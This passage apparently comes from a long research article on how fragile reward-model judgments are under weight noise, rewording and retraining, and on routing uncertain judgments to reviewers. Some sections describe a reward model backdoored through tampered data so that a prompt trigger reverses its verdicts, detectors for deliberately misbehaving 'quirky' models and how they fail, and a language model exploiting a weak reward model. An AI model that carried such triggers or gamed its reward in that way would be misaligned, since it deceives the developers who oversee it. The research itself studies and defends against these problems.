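| Harder mathematics | 63.3 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 |
| Olympiad problems | 38.0 | 48.3 | 52.5 | 49.8 |
| Programming | 64.3 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 74.4 |

The method in the last column uses no special copies. The original model answers each question many times, with the usual randomness in its choice of words, and its most common answer is used. Noise in the outputs did as well as noise in the weights with a fifth as many copies to choose from. When both methods had 5,000 copies, the difference was within statistical error in 22 of 28 comparisons, and each method did better in three of the other six.

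Dufour and colleagues conclude that the gains come from varied answers, selection and voting, but they do not rule out useful structure in the nearby weights. Their language experiments used models of up to 7 billion weights, while Gan and Isola found that specialists became more common as models grew, up to 32 billion weights.

For reward models, the reply suggests that noise in the weights may do little more than add noise to the scores. Suppose a researcher keeps the weights fixed and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 to every margin. Any judgment with a margin of 0.4 then flips 31% of the time, regardless of what the responses contain. This noise ranks judgments by margin alone, so if weight noise gave the same ranking, the weight-noise test would be unnecessary.

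The thickets debate does not settle whether weight sensitivity reveals anything that simpler signals miss. Both sides measured the accuracy of a group of altered models, but neither checked whether noise in the weights and noise in the outputs changed the same answers. The reply's method would also have no effect on a reward model, which has only one output, because adding the same random number to every response's score would not change any margin.

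One of the reply's results even supports looking beyond the margin. Dufour and colleagues tested how well the gradient of the outputs at the original weights predicts the effects of weight noise. At a noise scale of 0.001, it correctly predicted 89.7% of the cases in which noise changed the model's top token. The same linear approximation gives a reward model's flip probability, which depends on the gradient as well as the margin. However, the approximation worked only for small noise. It predicted 47.2% of the changes at a scale of 0.004 and 25.3% at 0.006.

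How much the gradient adds to the margin depends on how much its length varies between judgments. Suppose margins typically vary by a factor of 3 and gradient lengths by a factor of 1.5, independently of each other. On a logarithmic scale, the margin then correlates at 0.94 with the distance to a flip, so it is nearly as informative as the full calculation. If gradient lengths also vary by a factor of 3, the correlation falls to 0.71. It would fall further if pairs with large margins tended to have large gradients, which is plausible because very different responses can produce both. If margin and gradient length had a correlation of 0.5, for example, the margin's correlation with the distance would also be 0.5.

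The experiments on reward models do not settle this question. Ono and colleagues did not report how well the size of the advantage alone predicted which signs survived noise, and margins may account for most of the predictive power in Viswanathan and colleagues' experiments. Researchers could easily test this directly by ranking the same judgments by margin and by margin divided by gradient length, then checking which ranking better predicts the flips in retrained copies.

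In the reply, adding noise to a single block of the language model's layers produced much of the gain that came from adding noise to all the weights. If reward models behave similarly, researchers may be able to perturb a small part of the network and still see most of the flips.

### Changing the words instead of the weights

Rewording tests need no access to the weights. *reWordBench* applies 28 changes to the prompts and responses in RewardBench that should not affect which response is better. Some are mechanical, such as adding quotation marks or spaces around punctuation. Others imitate everyday noise, such as typing errors and paraphrases, and a few target one subject, such as code or mathematics. The researchers tested ten leading reward models, and all lost accuracy. Seven of the models output a score, and the most accurate of these lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

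Paraphrasing alone had a smaller effect. A reward model trained in the standard way lost 5.0 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary chat, 4.9 on reasoning and 11.8 on safety. At least that share of judgments flipped, and more did if paraphrasing also corrected some errors. Suppose a model is right on 85% of safety pairs and a paraphrase lowers that by 12 points. If the paraphrase also corrects a third of the wrong judgments, or 5% of all pairs, then 17% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong, for a total of 22% flipped.

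Rewording can also weaken a judgment without flipping it. *Reward Auditor* therefore compares the probability that a reward model gives to the better response before and after a change. If the probability falls from 0.98 to 0.60, the judgment stays the same, but the margin shrinks from 3.9 to 0.4. A small change to the weights could then flip the judgment, so how fragile it looks may depend on which wording a researcher tested.

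Searching for a wording that changes the judgment produces much higher flip rates. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), researchers started from judgments that four reward models got right. They calculated which words in each response most influenced the scores, had GPT-4o rewrite those words without changing the meaning, and repeated this until the judgment flipped, up to 15 times. They used two sets of response pairs, one testing harmlessness and the other truthfulness.

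| Reward model | Harmlessness: right at first | Of those, flipped | Truthfulness: right at first | Of those, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (Llama) | 61.9% | 41.0% | 28.4% | 63.1% |
| Skywork (Qwen) | 63.8% | 37.8% | 28.4% | 64.1% |
| Beaver | 53.0% | 53.2% | 14.4% | 60.0% |
| Model with a planted trigger | 73.9% | 30.7% | 63.6% | 27.7% |

These are worst cases, more like an adversarial search through the weights than random noise. Three of the models did far worse than chance on truthfulness before any rewording, so the few judgments they got right may have had small margins. The rewording was also not always neutral. In one example, it added a breezy opening to a measured reply to someone who drinks to feel better, and that change might deserve a lower score.

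The model in the last row learned from data that someone had tampered with to make a trigger in the prompt reverse its judgments. The trigger flipped more than 90% of the judgments the model had got right. Like the planted preference for hedging, the trigger comes from the training data, so retraining with a new seed would probably not expose it.

### Detecting reworded pairs

The same study tried to recognise the altered pairs from the reward model's internal states. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts an internal state into 16,384 features, most of which are zero for any one text. The researchers compared the features of the two responses in each pair and trained a small classifier to tell altered pairs from originals.

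They measured the detector's success by AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen altered pair higher than a randomly chosen original. Suppose two altered pairs score 3 and 1 and two originals score 2 and 0. The altered pair scores higher in three of the four comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

For paraphrased harmlessness pairs, the AUROC was between 0.98 and 0.99 with the sparse features but only between 0.54 and 0.59 with the raw internal states. Some of the sparse features' success came from detecting GPT-4o's style. When Claude wrote the paraphrases instead, the AUROC for one of the Skywork models fell from 0.99 to 0.90.

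This detector does not find fragile judgments in ordinary data. It compares rewritten pairs that flipped with pairs that had not been rewritten, so it could succeed just by detecting rewriting. To test whether it detects instability, researchers would need to compare paraphrases that flipped a judgment with paraphrases that did not. One of the study's controls also raises doubts. In the model with the planted trigger, suppressing the 200 features that rewriting had raised most repaired 35.4% of the flips caused by paraphrases, while suppressing 200 randomly chosen features repaired 34.8%.

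### Do rewording and weight changes flip the same judgments?

*reWordBench* and *Preference Instability in Reward Models* do not compare the flips they report with flips caused by weight changes. Some overlap is likely because judgments with small margins are easy to flip by any method. Suppose two methods each flip 36% of the judgments with small margins and 4% of those with large margins, and half of all judgments fall in each group. Each method then flips 20% of judgments overall, so if their flips were independent, both would flip the same judgment 4% of the time. The shared effect of the margin raises this to 6.6%, even though nothing else connects the methods. A useful comparison would therefore need to be made among judgments with similar margins.

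A judgment's sensitivity to weight noise can differ from its sensitivity to rewording. In the output layer, weight noise has the most effect when the internal states of the two responses are far apart, while rewording has the most effect when a new phrase moves an internal state in a direction along which the weights raise or lower the score.

Rewording should therefore be better at exposing a stable shortcut, as long as it changes the feature the shortcut uses. In RewardBench, for example, every correct mathematics answer happened to put its result in a box, and every wrong one put it under a heading. *reWordBench* swapped the two formats, and accuracy fell in one case from over 95% to 73%. A preference for boxed answers that came from the training data would probably survive retraining, and a paraphrase that kept the format would not expose it, but swapping the formats does.

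Changing the weights reveals more than rewording the question when a judgment depends on how training happened to go but not on the wording. Christian and colleagues' results on love and freedom partly illustrate this, since changing the starting model revealed a dependence that rewording the questions would have missed. The example is only partial because changing the starting model is a much larger change than adding noise or using a new fine-tuning seed.

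Rewording also suggests a remedy, which is to train the reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. In *reWordBench*, this training reduced the model's average loss of accuracy on altered chat prompts from 15.3 points to 7.9, and it also helped against changes that were not paraphrases. Accuracy on the original prompts fell from 93.6% to 90.5%. When language models used this reward model to choose responses, a chatbot acting as judge preferred the results to those from the standard reward model in up to 59% of cases. *reWordBench* did not measure whether the training also made judgments less sensitive to weight changes.

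### Local volume

*Per-Sample Gradients Show What Your Generative Model Knows* (2024) describes earlier research that judged single inputs by their effect on the weights, using gradients to recognise inputs unlike the training data. *Watch the Weights* (2025) argues for using weights over internal states because methods based on internal states can detect only behaviour that appears in the data a researcher feeds in. Developers often publish a model's weights but not its training data, so a hidden behaviour may never come up. But this argument supports examining weights without any inputs. A researcher who adds weight noise to test a particular judgment still has to choose the prompt and the responses, and would miss the same hidden behaviour.

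The most relevant test comes from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) defines a trained network's local volume as the probability that randomly drawn weights would land in the region around it where its behaviour stays nearly the same. Scherlis and Belrose estimate this by moving the weights in many random directions and recording how far they move in each before the network's outputs change by a fixed amount. Short distances mean a small volume and thus high sensitivity to weight changes.

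Researchers compare the logarithms of the volumes because the volumes themselves are extremely small and change greatly with small changes in distance. For a language model with 31 million weights, the estimated probability is one in a number with 360 million zeros. In a model with a million weights, making every distance 1% longer would multiply the volume by a number with more than 4,300 digits.

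Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier to do well on its training images but badly on a set of held-out ones. It had a smaller local volume than a normal classifier, and the difference was visible even on images where the two behaved alike. They suggested that the method might one day detect hidden or unwanted behaviour in language models. But they compared whole networks, and judging a reward model's verdicts requires a score for each input.

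### How local volume did against internal states

EleutherAI tried scoring individual inputs, expecting that unusual behaviour might break down faster when noise was added to the weights. The test used models from *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), which were trained to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others. Question topics included arithmetic, geography, science and the tone of texts. The detector was first given only easy questions with names that called for correct answers. It then had to detect when the model was following the faulty rule on harder questions with new names.

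The table gives average results for a Llama model with 8 billion weights. In the last column, the faulty rule gives a different answer from the correct one.

| What the detector treated as unusual | AUROC, all questions | AUROC, answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state isolated from its nearest trusted examples | 0.762 | 0.768 |
| Internal state far from the trusted average | 0.741 | 0.712 |
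| Small local volume | 0.380 | 0.346 |
| Unusual pattern of distances in fixed random directions | 0.572 | 0.599 |

Treating small volumes as suspicious was worse than guessing. The average for that row covers eight sets of questions and the others cover ten, but this is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Treating large volumes as suspicious instead would have given 0.620, still well below the methods based on internal states.

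An AUROC of 0.380 means that the model's behaviour tended to be harder to disturb when it was following the faulty rule. The faulty rules may have been simpler than the correct ones and so taken up more of weight space, as colour did in Scimeca and colleagues' image networks. Or the model may have been more confident when it followed them. Local volume measures how far the probabilities move, and the probabilities of confident answers are harder to move. At the tolerance Scherlis and Belrose mostly used, a yes-or-no answer reaches the limit when its probability falls from 0.60 to 0.53, which takes a shift of 0.29 in the margin. From 0.98, the probability has to fall to about 0.95, which takes a shift of about 0.86. Nobody appears to have checked which explanation is right.

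EleutherAI also tried to distinguish models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave from other models. Adding noise to internal states worked well, because the misbehaving models changed more than the others. With noise in the weights instead, they changed slightly less than the others, and neither a larger nor a smaller change was much use for identifying them. The two methods still differed when EleutherAI limited the weight noise to the layer where the other method had added its noise.

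Their explanation is that weights have no meaning of their own. Each weight helps store a compressed mixture of everything the model learned, so random changes to the weights do not correspond to anything a person could name. They have dropped local volume and now study how a model's behaviour depends on its training data, much as Verhoeven and colleagues did with reward models. The explanation is reasonable, but the experiments did not test it, and it does not account for an AUROC below 0.5.

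### What carries over to reward models

The result is evidence against the general hope that odd reasoning is sensitive to weight noise. It is weaker evidence about fragile judgments. The training data taught the faulty rule consistently, so the proposal gives no reason to expect answers based on that rule to flip. Local volume also measures how much the outputs change, regardless of whether an answer reverses. At the tolerance above, a drop in probability from 0.60 to 0.53 counts about the same as a drop from 0.51 to 0.44, but only the second crosses 0.5.

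The methods based on internal states also succeeded on a narrower range of tasks than an average of 0.762 suggests. According to EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2*, every detector did poorly on the Llama model outside arithmetic. Johnston and colleagues report average AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.97 on the five arithmetic tasks and 0.42 to 0.53 on the other five. On three of the non-arithmetic tasks, the model had not properly learned to switch between the two rules, so there was little to detect. But it had learned to switch when judging whether a text was positive or negative, the task closest to a value judgment, and the detectors still averaged only 0.53 there.

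Rewording did no better. Johnston and colleagues repeated each question after suggesting a possible answer and measured how far the model's response shifted. On a Mistral model, this gave an AUROC of 0.506, compared with 0.846 for the best method that used only internal states. The local volume tests used Llama, so we cannot tell from these results whether rewording and weight noise pick out the same inputs.

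In a reward model's output layer, the contrast between weights and internal states largely disappears. The second detector in the table uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a case lies from the average, relative to how much known cases vary in that direction. Its square is

(h − μ)ᵀV⁻¹(h − μ)

where h is the internal state, μ is the average for trusted examples and V is the table of their variances and covariances. If trusted examples typically vary by 10 units in one direction and by 0.1 in another, a case that is 1 unit from the average is ordinary in the first direction and ten standard deviations out in the second.

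The Laplace approximation for the output layer gives the margin a variance of the same form, uᵀH⁻¹u, where u is the difference between the internal states of the two responses and H is the matrix of curvatures. Both formulas give a large value when a case differs from familiar cases in a direction where the familiar cases hardly vary. A Laplace estimate for the output layer is therefore close to a method based on internal states, and it needs no noisy copies of the model. Adding equal noise in every direction ignores which directions the training data constrained, which may be one reason local volume did so badly.

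Altering the earlier layers could still reveal something that the last internal state does not. To find out, researchers could retrain a reward model several times and record which judgments flip. They could then predict those flips from the margin, the effect of rewording and the Laplace variance, and test whether the prediction improves when they add each judgment's sensitivity to noise in all the weights. If the AUROC rose only from 0.85 to 0.86, the extra computation would be hard to justify.

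## Could fragility decide which judgments people review?

Developers could use whichever measurement best predicts flips to decide which judgments to check first. They would estimate each judgment's flip rate, for example by retraining the reward model ten times, and rank the judgments from most to least fragile. A person or a stronger model would then review the most fragile ones, and developers would accept the rest without review.

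### Ten thousand judgments

A hypothetical reward model makes 10,000 judgments, 1,000 of which are wrong. Its developers flag the 1,500 most fragile, and 450 of those are wrong.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 1,050 | 1,500 |
| Not flagged | 550 | 7,950 | 8,500 |

Of the flagged judgments, 30% are wrong, compared with 10% of all judgments, so reviewing them finds errors at three times the rate of random checking. If the reviewers are always right, accuracy rises from 90% to 94.5%, compared with 91.5% if they check 1,500 random judgments instead. But they see only 45% of the errors, because the other 550 are in stable judgments, which nobody reviews.

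*RewardUQ* calls errors of this kind "confident false" and includes them in a score for comparing methods. One version of the score is the share of right judgments that are not flagged minus the share of wrong judgments that are not flagged. Here that is 0.88 minus 0.55, or 0.33. Random flagging would score 0 and perfect flagging would score 1.

Real reviewers make mistakes, so they only help if they are more accurate than the reward model on the flagged judgments. Here the reward model is right on 70% of those. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time would cut the errors among them from 450 to 300, and one who is right 70% of the time would not reduce them. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) put the most accurate judge first and sent that judge's least confident verdicts to weaker judges. For three types of error, accuracy peaked when the first judge sent on 20%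 to 30% of cases, then fell as it sent on more. For another type, sending on any cases made the results worse.

### Asking a stronger judge

The closest test on a reward model is in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025). They trained a variant that reads both responses together and outputs the margin directly, which removes the free constant. They then sent the comparisons it was least certain about to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before it answers.

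Their measure of uncertainty is close to weight-space sensitivity. Apart from a transformation of the internal state, it uses the same variance as the Laplace approximation for the output layer. But it leaves out the margin, so a comparison with a margin of 4 and one with a margin of 0.1 are equally likely to go to the judge if their variances match, even though the second flips far more easily.

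The table shows percentage accuracy on two public benchmarks. RM-Bench is harder because its wrong answers contain subtle errors and its writing styles can mislead.

| Share sent to the judge (RewardBench / RM-Bench) | RewardBench, most uncertain | RewardBench, random | RM-Bench, most uncertain | RM-Bench, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3 | 87.3 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| 1.9% / 2.0% | 88.0 | 87.2 | 68.7 | 68.5 |
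| 9.2% / 10.7% | 89.2 | 87.5 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| 24.1% / 26.7% | 90.6 | 88.2 | 76.6 | 73.5 |
| 42.5% / 44.1% | 91.6 | 89.1 | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| All | 92.3 | 92.3 | 88.1 | 88.1 |

When the judge reviewed only the uncertain comparisons, about a quarter of the total, it delivered two-thirds of its possible improvement on RewardBench and 43% on RM-Bench. That is 2.7 and 1.6 times the improvement expected from the same number of random comparisons. The judge took longer on uncertain comparisons, but reviewing them still gave better results than spending the same computing time on random ones.

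The method worked least well where style misled the reward model. On RM-Bench pairs whose wrong answer is the more elaborately written, the reward model was right only 44.9% of the time. When the method chose a quarter of all comparisons to send to the judge, it closed 35% of the gap to the judge's accuracy on these pairs, against 27% for random choice. On pairs whose right answer is the more elaborate, it closed 62% of the gap, against 32% for random choice. This is consistent with the concern that a spurious feature can produce stable errors.

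Results were mixed on safety, the category closest to value judgments. Choosing at random which prompts to send to the judge gave slightly higher accuracy than choosing by uncertainty on RewardBench's safety prompts (90.2% against 89.8% with about a quarter sent), but slightly lower accuracy on RM-Bench's. The judge was hardly more accurate than the reward model on safety, so neither method could improve accuracy much.

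### How much to send

A signal that takes less computation can do about as well on ordinary comparisons. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. They asked GPT-6 Astra instead whenever the probability of JEV's verdict was below 90%. In Bradley-Terry terms, they sent Astra every comparison with a margin smaller than about 2.2, without measuring weight sensitivity.

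They fixed the threshold in advance and tried it on 1,610 new pairs. The rule sent 31.5% of them to GPT-6, including 85% of the pairs JEV had got wrong. Accuracy rose from 90.9% to 93.4%, higher than the 92.5% GPT-6 reached alone, because the two models made different mistakes. Any method based on flips would have to beat this kind of result to justify its extra computation.

The right share to review depends heavily on the material. The rule sent a quarter of the RewardBench pairs for review, but 65% of difficult questions about knowledge, logic, mathematics and code. In a later live test on two new collections, matching GPT-6's accuracy required reviewing 74%. Choosing the threshold is also risky when labelled examples are scarce. With about 100 examples, picking the loosest threshold that looked safe led to a loss of more than two points about 45% of the time. Allowing for sampling error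 cut that risk to about 5%.

The same study shows that a real reward model can be wrong even when its margin is large. Li and colleagues let a Skywork reward model decide every pair on which its margin was at least 4, and sent the rest to GPT-6. On RewardBench, this combination beat GPT-6 alone by 2.8 points, but on 270 of the difficult questions it was 6.7 points worse. The reward model had decided about 91 of those 270, so it must have been wrong on at least 18, or 20%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, margins of at least 4 imply an error rate below 2%.

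Flip rates might have caught some of those errors, but nobody appears to have checked.

A second model is also unlikely to catch errors it shares. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared JEV with three inexpensive language models on tasks such as grading essays and rating chatbot replies, using human ratings as the standard. When JEV was wrong and most confident, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies also repeated those errors. Sending JEV's doubtful verdicts to one of the three inexpensive models raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with the best possible thresholds.

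This result is less encouraging than the one with GPT-6, and the tasks may explain part of the difference. A strong model can often check whether a proof or a program is correct, but it has no comparable way to determine how engaging a reply is. Many value judgments are more like rating engagement.

### New labels for retraining

A reviewer's verdict settles only one comparison, but a reward model scores huge numbers of new responses while it guides training, so developers could add the verdicts to the preference data and retrain the reward model. Active learning is the practice of choosing which examples to label, and fragility is a natural basis for that choice.

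Fragile pairs don't seem to make especially good training data, though. Melikidze and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which two responses to label, using labels from a large language model. One method chose the pair with the widest range of plausible preference probabilities, which is close to choosing the most fragile pair. Another chose the pair in which one response could beat the other by the largest plausible margin.

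| How they chose pairs | Reward model's score on RewardBench 2 | Average gain for a language model trained on the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8% | 4.6 points |
| Most uncertain | 58.7% | 1.6 points |
| Largest plausible gap | 62.9% | 12.0 points |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of less than two points on RewardBench 2 as noise. By that standard, choosing uncertain pairs had no clear benefit over random choice for the reward model, and it harmed the language model. They suggest that pairs with a clear difference in quality give a cleaner training signal than pairs of similar answers. A judgment can therefore be worth checking even if it isn't very useful as a training example.

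Other results are mixed. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) used a public collection of comparisons between assistant replies, and found that choosing uncertain comparisons lagged at first but later came close to the best method. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that active learning had almost no advantage over random choice and took about 20 times the computing time per round. But their method selected prompts on which the language model was unsure what to write, then took the pairs with the largest gaps in implied reward, so the study doesn't test whether labelling fragile judgments helps.

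The method closest to weight-space sensitivity has so far been tried only on control tasks. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) maintain a Gaussian distribution over a small number of combinations of a reward model's weights. They sample many reward models from it, ask for the label that would be most informative about the weights, and update the distribution after each answer. The method needed no more labels than ensembles or dropout and ran much faster.

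### Too little data or too little agreement

Zhou and Biyik's rule for choosing comparisons also separates two causes of fragility that a flip rate mixes together. It values a label at

H(average probability) − average of H(each model's probability)

where H measures the uncertainty of a two-way choice in bits. H is 1 at a probability of 50% and about 0.29 at 95% or 5%. Imagine two comparisons, each of which flips in half of all retrained models.

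| | Probability in half the models | Probability in the other half | Flip rate | Value of one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First comparison | 0.95 | 0.05 | 50% | 0.71 bits |
| Second comparison | 0.52 | 0.48 | 50% | 0.001 bits |

In the first comparison, each model is confident but the models disagree, so the training data did not settle the comparison. A new label would rule out many of the models. In the second, every model already predicts that labellers will split almost evenly, so one more label would hardly change anything. A list ranked by flip rate would still rank the two comparisons equally.

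An even split can mean that the two responses are equally good or that people disagree about which is better. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a blunt answer to a question about a friend's failing marriage, and 40% prefer a gentle one. A reviewer from the same population would contradict the majority 40% of the time, and recording that verdict as a correction would hide the disagreement. More labels would move the margin toward about 0.4, which correctly reflects the split but is still small enough to flip easily.

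The usual reward model can't record such disagreement in any other way. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that a Bradley-Terry model can represent split votes only by shrinking the margin. Their alternative gives each response an average quality r and a spread s, and replaces the Bradley-Terry formula with

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r of A − r of B) / √(s² of A + s² of B))

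Comparisons alone can't determine these numbers, because doubling every r and every s leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Fang and colleagues prove that two extra labels per response solve the problem. Each one records whether the response clears a fixed standard, such as "acceptable" or "excellent". If the standards lie at −1 and 1 on the quality scale, and z₁ and z₂ are the bell-curve positions that match the shares of people who think the response clears them, then

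s = 2 / (z₁ − z₂) and r = −1 + s × z₁

| | Call it acceptable | Call it excellent | Average quality | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 84% | 16% | 0 | 1 |
| Response B | 69% | 31% | 0 | 2 |

People rate the two responses equally on average, but their opinions of B are twice as spread out. On four datasets with divided preferences, the method predicted people's choices better than the alternatives and led to better language models. Other reward models and language models supplied the extra labels in these tests, so the estimated spreads may partly reflect how those models label responses. The spread also measures how much people's opinions vary, not how much retraining would change a score. A developer would need both measurements to know whether to collect more labels or to accept that people disagree.

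Xu and colleagues make a similar distinction by leaving the margin out of their uncertainty measure. A small margin may reflect disagreement that no judge can remove, while a large variance reflects gaps in the data. They also let the judge declare a tie, and human reviewers should probably have that option too.

### Audits and reconciliation

Proposals for classifiers have gone further than those for reward models. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* describes an audit that sends inconsistent predictions to an expert. A prediction counts as consistent if an ensemble of equally accurate models supports it by a wide margin and each model's answer stays stable under small changes to its internal representation of the input. The paper calls a wrong prediction that escapes review an audit risk, and a right one that goes to review an audit cost. The invented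 reward model would have 550 audit risks and 1,050 audit costs.

In tests on language tasks and tables of data, auditing an ensemble let far fewer errors through than auditing a single model, but sent moderately more cases for review. Fairly small ensembles did nearly as well as a much larger one. The framework assumes that the expert is always right, which is reasonable for factual questions but a poor assumption for contested values.

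*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* makes a legal argument for something similar. The EU's AI Act sets accuracy requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job interview or a university place. The paper argues that developers must report accuracy for specific persons as well as on average, and that a system cannot make a reliable prediction about someone if equally accurate models disagree about that person. It recommends that developers retrain their models, measure the disagreement on each case, and give the results to the organisations that use the system, so that a person can review the doubtful cases. The analysis covers the Act as adopted, without the amendments that the European Commission has since proposed.

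The legal argument doesn't apply directly to a reward model, which ranks texts and doesn't decide people's applications. But the model's developers could report how much retrained copies disagree on each kind of prompt, along with the usual accuracy figures.

Another response to conflicting models is to edit them until they agree. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) do this in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*. Their method repeatedly finds the two classifiers that disagree most and checks them against held-out labels. Suppose one gives a group of cases an average probability of 0.8 of being positive, the other gives 0.3, and 70% of the cases are positive. The second is further off, so the method moves its predictions towards the labels and towards the average of all the models. It then applies the same correction to new cases on which the two disagree in the same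 direction. Disagreement often fell close to zero while accuracy stayed competitive.

Applied to reward models, this method would use people's labels to settle whole groups of fragile judgments at once, which takes less effort than reviewing them one by one. As Haghighat and colleagues acknowledge, it would not correct a bias that all the models share, because it starts from disagreements between the models.

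### Errors that no flag reaches

Reviewers who know that software has flagged the doubtful judgments may assume that the other 8,500 are sound, although about one in 15 is wrong. Checking a random sample of 200 unflagged judgments would guard against this. The sample would contain about 13 errors, giving an estimated error rate of 6.5%, plus or minus 3.4 points, and would add 13% to the reviewers' work. People should do this check themselves, since Rao and Callison-Burch's results suggest that another model would approve many of the most confident errors.

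Optimising a language model against the reward model poses a harder problem. Suppose the language model could pick up either of two useless habits. One raises the score by a point under every retrained reward model, while the other raises it under half of them and lowers it under the rest. Reviewers would find the second habit because the reward models disagree about it. The first would still raise the score, so training would make it more common, as happened with lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

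Oh and colleagues observed a language model exploiting a weak reward model. The language model's win rate against the starting model, as judged by the reward model, often exceeded 90%, while its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by over 10 points. They didn't test whether the reward model's errors were stable.

Developers can reduce this risk by repeating the review throughout training, on responses from the current language model. Xu and colleagues automated this review. When they sent a selected 18% of comparisons to the judge, the trained model won 29.8% of its contests on a benchmark of difficult requests. It won 28.5% when they sent a similar number of random comparisons, and 28.1% with no judge. The gain is small, and the review would still miss a stable error unless the comparisons sent happened to include it.

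The last objection is that developers can lower flip rates without improving the reward model's judgments. They could train ten copies of a reward model on one older model's verdicts instead of on labellers' choices. The copies would probably agree on nearly everything, including the older model's mistakes. Methods that aim to improve accuracy can have a similar effect. In one step, Haghighat and colleagues treat a label as an error if the good models confidently predict the opposite, and in one version they flip that label before retraining. In preference data, the labels that models fail to predict include the exceptions that Verhoeven and colleagues found, such as a labeller's choice of a very short answer or a refusal. Flipping those labels would make the models more stable by reinforcing the shortcut. Developers who use such methods should measure flips beforehand, keep the original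 labels, and ask people to review the disputed ones before changing any.
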